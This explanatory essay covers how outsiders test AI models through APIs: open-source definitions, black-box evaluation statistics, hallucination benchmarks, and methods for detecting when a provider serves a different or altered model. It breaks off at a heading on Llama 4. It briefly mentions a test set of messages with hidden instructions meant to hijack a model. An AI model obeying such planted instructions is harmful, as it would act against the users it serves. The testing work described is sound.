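Musk announced the August release with the words "We are making X open source." That fairly describes the code, which X published under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Whether an AI system counts as open source depends on which components besides the code have to be public.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. InfoQ's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) lists three requirements: the complete code for processing the data and training the model, the weights, and detailed information about where the training data came from and how the developer selected and processed that data. The information must be good enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This standard is sensible because even a perfect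 rerun would not normally reproduce the same weights. The definition also covers parts of a system, so a developer who releases "open source weights" must also release the code and data information behind them.

The Model Openness Framework grades releases in three classes. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, its final weights and documentation such as a model card. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the highest adds the training data and the code used to prepare it. A release that includes all the code but not the weights meets neither the requirements for the lowest class nor the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

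Many well-known models with public weights also fall short of the definition. The Decoder names Meta's Llama, and slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open source within organisations, add Mixtral and IBM's Granite. A later version of Granite came first in the 2025 transparency index, so a developer can disclose a great deal without meeting the definition. The same slides list StarCoder and BLOOM as examples of open-source AI, but both models' licences forbid certain uses, which seems to conflict with the definition's requirement that people may use a system for any purpose.

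Some also argue that the definition requires too little, because it lets a developer describe some of the training data without publishing them. All Things Open defends this choice because European Union law allows developers to train on some copyrighted text that they may not redistribute, and because a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on private medical records. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does require developers to share all the data they legally can. These are good reasons for the compromise, but it limits what testers can check. To find out whether a medical model's training data included the test questions, a tester has to search the data, and even a detailed description will usually not be enough.

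## What can a tester establish by querying an API?

Most of a model's limitations lie in its weights, so a tester who has only the code and a public API must look for them by questioning the model and studying its answers. The tester can settle some claims about the model with a single question, but not others even with millions.

### The steps of a black-box evaluation

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is a black-box evaluation that shows the usual steps well. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that makes small decisions for other software, such as which department should get a customer's email. A program sends Jev some material and a question, and Jev returns a choice from a list of options, a score on a scale or the probability that a statement is true, but it writes no text. TypeSafe AI keeps Jev's size, architecture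 and training data private, so the team tested it through the API.

The tester starts by choosing a claim that a result can contradict, such as "Jev correctly answers at least 90% of multiple-choice reading questions in Nigerian Fulfulde." This claim specifies a task, a set of inputs and a standard, whereas "Jev is weak in African languages" is too vague.

A tester's inputs should resemble whatever the claim is about. The Jev team used 37 public datasets, partly to cover the uses that TypeSafe AI advertises, and ran nearly all of them in full. They removed the mathematics and coding tasks from one large collection, BIG-bench, because TypeSafe AI advises customers to leave arithmetic to ordinary code. This exclusion is fair to Jev as a product, but it means the BIG-bench score doesn't measure how well Jev does arithmetic.

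The tester then fixes every setting that could affect the answers. Deußer and colleagues used a single version, jev-1.13.0, because a provider may otherwise change the model halfway through a test. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from separate data and made no changes after that. Otherwise, a tester can keep rewording a question until the score suits them. Even the labels on the answer options can matter. An early version of the test used numbers, and the label "36" appeared in a question about the element with atomic number 36.

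For models that write text, the settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests most leading models, uses a temperature of 0 for models that answer at once and 0.6 for models that reason at length first, unless the developer recommends another value (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

Collecting the outputs can be cheap. The Jev team sent 346,010 requests in five and a quarter hours for $9.15, and the API answered all but one, which was too long. If a model's answers vary, the tester should ask each question several times. Artificial Analysis asks each question only once in some of its larger tests but three to five times in several smaller ones, where a lucky answer would change the score more. When the API returns an error, the company repeats the request up to 30 times, so that a server fault doesn't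 count as a wrong answer.

Scoring is easy when the model picks from a list, but harder when it writes freely, because a question may have many acceptable answers and each response has to be judged. Artificial Analysis uses another model to grade the answers in its test of factual knowledge. Michaelov and colleagues warn that all automatic methods for scoring free text, including this one, are noisy and make systematic errors. Such errors limit how small a failure rate the tester can measure. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, a model that never fails will appear to fail 1% of the time.

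Finally, the tester reports the uncertainty. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

Jev correctly sorted 96.5% of 25,000 film reviews into positive and negative, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. On a set of 116 messages, some containing hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, it scored 74.1%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the team tested on the same requests, scored 76.7% on that set. The difference is three messages, which is too small to suggest that Qwen is better at the task.

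Deußer and colleagues published their code and every response they received. Anyone can rescore the answers without paying for new queries, or send the same requests to a later version of Jev to see what has changed.

### Proving that a model is unreliable

A single invented title disproves the claim that a model never invents books. The tester needs no statistics, only a record of the request and the answer. Michaelov and colleagues call such evidence an existence proof and accept it even from closed models, which they define as systems that take in text and return text through a hidden procedure.

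A single example of a failure doesn't show how common that failure is. A tester who looks for failures by choosing each question based on the previous answers will usually find one sooner than a tester who draws questions at random. But the share of bad answers in such a search is a poor estimate of the share in ordinary use.

The opposite claim, that a model has no such failure, is one that querying can't prove. Let q be the probability that the model fails on a question of some kind. The probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

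(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which a tester would see no failures in n trials less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
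| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A run of 3,000 queries without a failure is a good result for many purposes, but the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a developer with ten million uses a day would have 10,000 failures a day.

More trials lower the bound but never bring it to zero. They are affordable for a model like Jev, since three million requests would cost about $80 and take less than two days at the price and maximum speed of the published evaluation. Leading text-writing models cost much more per answer. At an assumed five cents each, three million answers would cost $150,000. For both kinds of model, the harder part is probably finding three million realistic questions and marking the answers reliably.

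The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Asking one question 3,000 times bounds the failure rate for that question alone. Asking 300 questions ten times each provides less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. In the extreme case where a model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the nine repeats of each question add nothing and the bound is 1%.

A more serious assumption is that the test questions resemble real use. Suppose that 98% of a model's users write in English, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 2% write in Wolof, where it fails 60% of the time. The overall failure rate is

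0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. A tester who uses only English questions will measure 0.1%, however many they ask, and will understate the overall rate by a factor of 13. For the Wolof speakers the result is off by a factor of 600. Outsiders seldom know what a model's users really ask, so they have to guess at the right mixture or report each group separately. Separate figures are usually more helpful, because readers can apply the ones that fit their own use.

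### Why failure does not prove an inability

Querying an API can refute a claim that a model is unable to do something more easily than it can confirm one. A good paragraph of Wolof from a model refutes the claim that it can't write Wolof. A correct pick from four options is weaker evidence, since guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Repeated failures may only show that the tester asked badly. Testers call the effort to get a model's best possible performance elicitation, and better elicitation can turn failures into successes.

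In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depending on the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and sends back its moves. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar puzzle environments behave. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called Provider Adapter. The blogger Simon Willison explains that Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that Astra can build on earlier work.

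A tester who had seen only the lower score could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve the hardest puzzles. Some researchers objected that the higher score depended on special software. That objection matters when comparing Astra with rival models or predicting what a customer will get from a plain API call, but not when determining whether the model can solve the puzzles.

One dataset in the Jev evaluation tests whether the model can spot unfair clauses in online terms of service. Jev gives each clause a probability of being unfair, and the user chooses the cutoff for flagging it. With a cutoff of 50%, Jev scored 0.50 on a measure that penalizes both missed clauses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Deußer and colleagues then used separate examples to choose better cutoffs, and the score rose to 0.75, although Jev's probabilities had not changed.

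The same adjustment left Jev's score unchanged at 0.20 on a dataset of clauses from German consumer contracts, where the model has to say which ones are void under German law. This is better evidence of a real weakness, because an obvious remedy failed, but it isn't proof. The team didn't give Jev worked examples or the relevant statutes, and either might have helped.

Only a few inabilities, such as an input limit that a reader can find in the source code, hold no matter how anyone prompts the model. A careful tester therefore describes an inability together with the attempts to overcome it. Others can build on or refute a claim such as "The model failed all 200 tasks with three wordings, worked examples and a calculator."

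### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis uses APIs to run one of the largest current tests of how unreliable models are. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark contains 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The tester asks each question once, and a grading model marks the reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

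incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

In November 2026, the company reported this rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* The benchmark's page lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at "high", so each figure applies to a model at a particular setting.

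It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of all answers that are false. The benchmark page also gives a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. If a is the share of correct answers and h is the hallucination rate, then

net score = a − h(1 − a)

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Solving for a gives these approximate results:

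| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the user can check it.

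The difference between the hallucination rate and the share of wrong answers was even larger for an earlier OpenAI model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on an older version of the test, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly.

A low rate also doesn't imply that a model knows much. At one point, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. For this reason, the company publishes accuracy alongside the rate. When it launched the benchmark, it argued that the usual practice of rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones gives developers an incentive to build models that always guess (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

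These results show that each of the four models is unreliable in this way, and they measure the problem fairly precisely. The rate for Opus 5.5 is based on roughly 1,040 questions that it did not answer correctly, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Outsiders can read only some of the questions, because the company keeps the others private to stop developers from training on them. But when the company compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions, the scores differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the public questions seem to be a fair sample.

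The rates don't measure how often models give false answers in ordinary use. The latest version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe or an email summary will probably see invented facts less often than they occur on the test.

Organisations also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which was changed to 2% within three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with the 59% that Artificial Analysis measured for a later version of Astra, unless the two organisations used similar questions and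 the same denominator. A tester with API access can at least choose one definition and apply it to every model.

### What querying found in Jev

TypeSafe AI publishes a list of Jev's known weak spots, and Deußer and colleagues checked parts of it. The company describes English as Jev's primary language. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties with four options per question, Jev answered 97.2% of the English questions correctly. The median across all varieties was 91.1%, and the lowest score was 37.4%, for Nigerian Fulfulde. On a separate test with seven options per question, Jev scored 19.6% for Santali in the Ol Chiki script, which is close to guessing. Jev tended to do badly in the same languages on both tests, so the problem is probably the language itself rather than a quirk of one dataset.

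A tester can learn how a model fails, as well as how often, by querying it. In FrozenLake, a simple game, the player crosses slippery ice dotted with holes, and researchers can calculate the best move from every square. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole. In a test of 134 simulated household tasks, it completed 35% and often repeated an action that had just had no effect. A developer who wants to use Jev to control other software would learn more from these two habits than from an average score.

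The team also found a difference between Jev's results on two exams that they could not explain. TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Jev did worse in subjects that require calculation. But on MMLU, a widely used English exam, it did better in those subjects, scoring 94.3% against 91.3% in the rest. Qwen and a second open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B, did worse in the calculation subjects on both exams. Jev's MMLU result is surprising for a model that answers in one step without any working, and it raised the suspicion that Jev had seen the MMLU questions in training.

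Deußer and colleagues designed two further tests. In the first, they reordered the options, which should have lowered Jev's score if it had memorised the letter of each right answer. The score stayed at 94.3%. In the second, they removed the questions and showed Jev only the subject and the four options. Its score fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it could not have been recognising the right answers without the questions.

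That leaves two explanations: Jev may have memorised questions with their answers, or it may be able to do these calculations. The team considers exposure in training more plausible but writes that nobody can confirm it without access to the training data. A further black-box test, which the team left to future work, could still help distinguish the two. If someone changed the numbers in the problems and Jev's score collapsed, memorisation would be much the better explanation.

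### What text output withholds

Someone with a language model's weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next word, but most API users see only the words it generates. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem, and it rules out several kinds of test.

One of their examples is medical diagnosis. A doctor who consults a model needs to know how confident it is in its first suggestion, and most methods for estimating confidence use the model's probabilities. The doctor could ask the model for a percentage, but the model has no direct access to its probabilities, so its answer may not match them.

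Another example tests common sense by having a model complete a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something else. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is a different word, such as "clothes". A tester with the weights can look up both probabilities, but a tester with a text-only API keeps seeing "clothes". Asking the model which word fits better changes the task from continuing a sentence to answering a question about it. Michaelov and colleagues note that this kind of change seems to favour larger models with more training in answering questions, so it can make commercial models look better than they are.

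A tester could try to estimate the missing probabilities by repeating the request and counting. By the formula for clean runs, the tester needs about 3/r answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a word with probability r at least once. For a word with a probability of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 requests. Someone who has the weights needs only a single calculation. If the provider's software discards unlikely words before choosing, as some common methods do, the word will never appear.

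Some APIs return probabilities for the words that the model wrote, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired or superseded, that gave the probability of a word chosen by the user. Jev comes close, since its API returns a probability for every option on a list supplied by the user. This let Deußer and colleagues check whether, for example, answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. For choices from a list, the probabilities were close to the actual accuracy, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. When the team asked about many labels at once, such as which of 28 emotions a comment expressed, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although only 4% of the labels applied. A tester who saw only the final answers would have noticed too many positives but could not have measured the overconfidence that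 produced them.

Michaelov and colleagues sum up which scientific conclusions each type of model can support:

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generate a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
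| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that the provider would first have to remove certain obstacles. It would have to guarantee that the model stays the same for measurements to be reliable. Testers would also need a way to separate the model from any hidden components around it to make comparisons, and information such as the missing probabilities to draw explanations from its outputs.

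The first row is the most encouraging for anyone interested in limitations, because an existence proof is enough to show that a model is unreliable. The third row seems a little harsh. Michaelov and colleagues themselves allow that if the version problem were solved, researchers could evaluate a closed model as a complete commercial product, as long as they did not try to explain its behavior. The Jev evaluation comes close to solving the version problem, since it names the version and preserves the responses. Its figures describe what customers could buy at the time, which is what most customers want to know.

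### The case for black-box testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more positive case for querying. It argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, the weakest form of access to a finished model, because only the finished model shows how the system behaves. The training data, the training procedure and the untrained architecture can give an auditor only warning signs.

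The paper also credits black-box access with some advantages over deeper access. Companies can grant it without revealing trade secrets or private data. Black-box tests don't depend on how a model works inside, so an auditor can use the same test on many systems and keep using it after a developer changes the architecture. The Jev team relied on being able to use the same test on different systems when it compared its model with two open-weight models, as does Artificial Analysis when it ranks dozens of models on the same questions. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet arisen.

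The paper's comparison with human decisions is especially persuasive. Where people make a company's hiring decisions, an auditor testing for discrimination would have to assemble the staff and ask them to judge invented applications. That would be slow, and the staff could hide their real preferences. An auditor can send a hiring model thousands of applications in an afternoon. The paper's further claim that the results are guaranteed to match the model's behaviour in practice is too strong, because it assumes that the auditor and the public are using the same system. The paper itself lists protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

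It also accepts that black-box audits can't reveal what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice, and that they may not explain why a particular person got a bad decision. Casper and colleagues take such gaps as grounds for demanding much deeper access. The gaps matter a great deal for assigning blame, but less for finding out whether a model fails at a task.

The paper proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only when the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Suppose a developer claims its model fails on at most 1% of a certain kind of question, and an auditor sends the model 300 such questions.

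If the auditor presumes that the claim is true, they need at least seven failures to reject it, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. If the auditor presumes that the claim is false, the model must answer all 300 questions without a failure for them to accept it, because a model with a 1% failure rate would do so only about 5% of the time. With one to six failures, the auditor keeps their original presumption.

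The calculation requires a stated distribution of inputs, because a failure rate is meaningless unless the reader knows which questions it covers. It also applies to only one claim at a time. An auditor who tests 37 true claims, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect to wrongly reject about two of them.

The choice of presumption also affects how willing developers are to cooperate. A developer has little reason to make testing easier if auditors presume its claim is true, because fewer queries make it less likely that anyone will find enough failures to reject the claim. If auditors presume the claim is false, the developer needs evidence to support it and so has a reason to allow more testing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The paper notes that the city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant"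 but do not specify which presumption the data should overturn.

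## Is the model behind the API the one that was published?

Test results from an API describe whatever the provider was running at the time, so they are evidence about the published model only if the two are the same. If the developer published the weights, a tester can run them and compare the answers with the API's. If the developer published only code, the tester has no complete model to compare with and can only check whether the API behaves as the code implies and whether its behavior stays the same over time.

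The code allows a few direct checks. Suppose the published code limits inputs to 8,000 tokens, but the API correctly compares the first and last lines of a 20,000-token file. The provider must be running different code or have added something to the model, such as a search tool.

### How the two can differ

A provider may serve a newer version under the same name. Michaelov and colleagues counted three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the default version may change with each release. A provider may also quantize the weights, which means storing each number less precisely (0.7312 might become 0.73) to save memory. Or it may answer some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

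An API can also behave differently from the published model when the weights are the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered hidden instructions because of rogue employees or faulty updates. It also cites faults in Anthropic's servers that made Claude's answers worse for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Filters can block or change an answer after the model has written it. Sampling settings, such as temperature, also vary. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one model developer's own service reduces the probability of words that have already appeared in an answer.

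One of the two problems Michaelov and colleagues identify is versioning. Past outputs are informative about a model only if its name still refers to the same system. If a provider changes the system without saying so, a tester's results may be out of date before they are published. If the provider retires the version, nobody can repeat the test.

The credit assignment problem is that a tester can't tell which part of a hosted system caused its behaviour. Suppose an API answers every Wolof question with "I can't help with that." The model may be unable to read Wolof, a hidden instruction may restrict it to English, or a filter may have misclassified Wolof as gibberish. All three are limitations of the service, but only the first is a limitation of the model. Keeping the version fixed would make the refusal repeatable, but the tester still wouldn't know its cause.

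### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Changes in a model are hard to interpret even when its versions are labeled by date. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models were asked to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four because the June version left out the reasoning.

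Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not reveal a factor. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, they mostly listed possible divisors without dividing by any of them.

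Suppose that a model says "prime" with probability g, whatever the number is. It will score g on primes and 1 − g on composites. On an even mixture, it will score

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½

Suppose a model asked whether numbers are prime says yes 97.6% of the time, regardless of the number, and a later version says yes only 2.4% of the time. Its score on primes falls from 97.6% to 2.4%, but its score on an equal mixture of primes and composites stays at 50%. A test that uses only primes therefore measures how often the model says yes.

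Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning how it responds to a particular prompt. Regular fine-tuning (further training) can change behaviour a lot while leaving most capabilities intact. In this case, neither version of GPT-4 could reliably recognise primes, but the choice of questions hid this in the March version.

The change in behaviour was still real and could cause trouble for users. Chen and colleagues also found that an automatic judge accepted only 10% of GPT-4's programs as submitted, down from 52%. One likely reason is that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which kept the judge from running it. A company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into other software would have seen the same failures. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

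Both sides could run these tests because OpenAI had kept the March snapshots available, though at the time it did so for only a few months. Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 are now gone, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

### Comparing an API with published weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether the model behind an API matches a reference by using a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and the reference, using the same settings. The reference can be the tester's own copy of the weights or the API itself at an earlier date.

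In their main experiments, the prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The tester collects about ten continuations per prompt from each source. Even two continuations from the same model will usually differ, so the test looks at how similar they are on average. It takes two continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Let A be the average count for two continuations from the reference, B the average for two from the API, and C the average for one of each. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

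MMD = A + B − 2C

If both sources run the same model, A, B and C should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. If A is 6, B is 7 and C is 5, the MMD is 3. To judge whether 3 is large, the tester can pool all the continuations, split them at random into two groups, calculate the MMD again, and repeat the split and calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 3 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

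Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. With about ten continuations per prompt, it detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples.

They then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model. Nine companies ran these endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Some rounding of the weights is normal, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version.

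| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could affect the answers. Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers for similar questions, and Together AI mentioned quantization. Together AI nevertheless passed every test, so a pass may not mean that a provider runs the weights unaltered. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

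Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, the output of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the output of Meta's weights as that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause, but Perplexity's sample answers were unusually similar to one another, which a change in sampling settings could explain.

Different answers are not necessarily worse. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between them. A tester who finds a mismatch therefore cannot tell from it alone whether the published model shares the API's weaknesses. The 11 failures are a good reason to repeat a test on the weights, which takes little compute for a small model.

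### Substitutions that are harder to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how a dishonest provider could escape detection in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. If the provider sends only a fifth of requests to a quantized model, Model Equality Testing flags it about as often as it flags an honest provider. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models can usually identify themselves only by family name, and a hidden instruction can change even that answer.

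An alternative is to turn off the randomness and check that the API's answers match a local copy's word for word, but honest providers would fail this check too. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change some words. When Cai and colleagues tried the check with 100 questions, the answers never matched exactly.

An average benchmark score from a quantized endpoint is often a good estimate of the published weights' score, but it is less reliable for small models and hard tasks. Quantization lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 78.2% to 77.8%. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more on a set of mathematics problems, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%.

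*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, addresses both partial substitution and the variety of honest settings. It needs the weights of the advertised model, but only text from the API. The tester runs each answer through the weights and measures how surprising its words are, giving a word with probability q a surprise of −log q. The answer's score is

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

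An unusual sampling setting tends to shift all the answers' scores together, so the method adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It compares this count with a threshold from local runs of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The team also simulated providers that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. API-TAIL detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, while an adapted version of Model Equality Testing detected none in the cases where the team tried it. A model's previous release, served under the new version's name, was one of the hardest substitutes to detect. It was the substitute in the other three combinations, and in one of them API-TAIL never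 detected it.

### Watching an API for changes

A tester without the weights can find out whether an API has changed since an earlier test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the API returns for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In trials it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

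The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, so this doesn't show that open models change more often. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

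The main drawback is that few APIs return the probabilities. The team found that 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. The newer method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the output text. It relies on finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always get the same first token, but these prompts sometimes get one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one of the two tokens appears.

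A short run can look like a broken tie by chance. If both tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one with probability

2 × (½)³ = ¼

With five such prompts, the probability that this happens on all of them is (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%. The team used five prompts when it could find that many and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

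| Method | Weights needed? | Probabilities from the API needed? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Only to compare with the published model | No | The API's answers differ from the reference |
| API-TAIL | Yes | No | Some answers probably come from another model |
| Log probability tracking | No | Yes | The API has changed |
| Tied prompts | No | No | The API has changed |

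When a developer publishes code but keeps the weights private, testers can use these methods only to look for changes. Finding none over six months would suggest that a test result from the first month still holds, but it would not show that the API was running the published code at any point in that time.

### Unofficial APIs

Some researchers reach models through resellers, so they also have to trust the reseller's claims. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The team began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs and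 eventually found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. They compared eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, with the official APIs. One test, fingerprinting, sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the match was correct but unusually weak.

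Fingerprinting seems accurate enough to support the overall result. On six endpoints the team built itself, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, the team should expect fewer than one false mismatch among 24 honest endpoints. The individual matches are less certain. Two services' versions of GPT-5 were matched to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly score so well, so the fingerprinting may have misidentified the substitute. In another case, the advertised GPT-5 mini was matched to the full GPT-5, which a service would have little financial reason to substitute because it costs more to run.

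A mismatch can seriously distort a study of a model's limitations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam, through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported a serious medical weakness that the official service did not have. Fingerprinting would not have revealed the problem, because the model's fingerprints matched at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but disabled or sharply limited its reasoning to save money.

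These measurements cover three services over a few months, and the team doesn't generalize them to the other 14. The price of an endpoint did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

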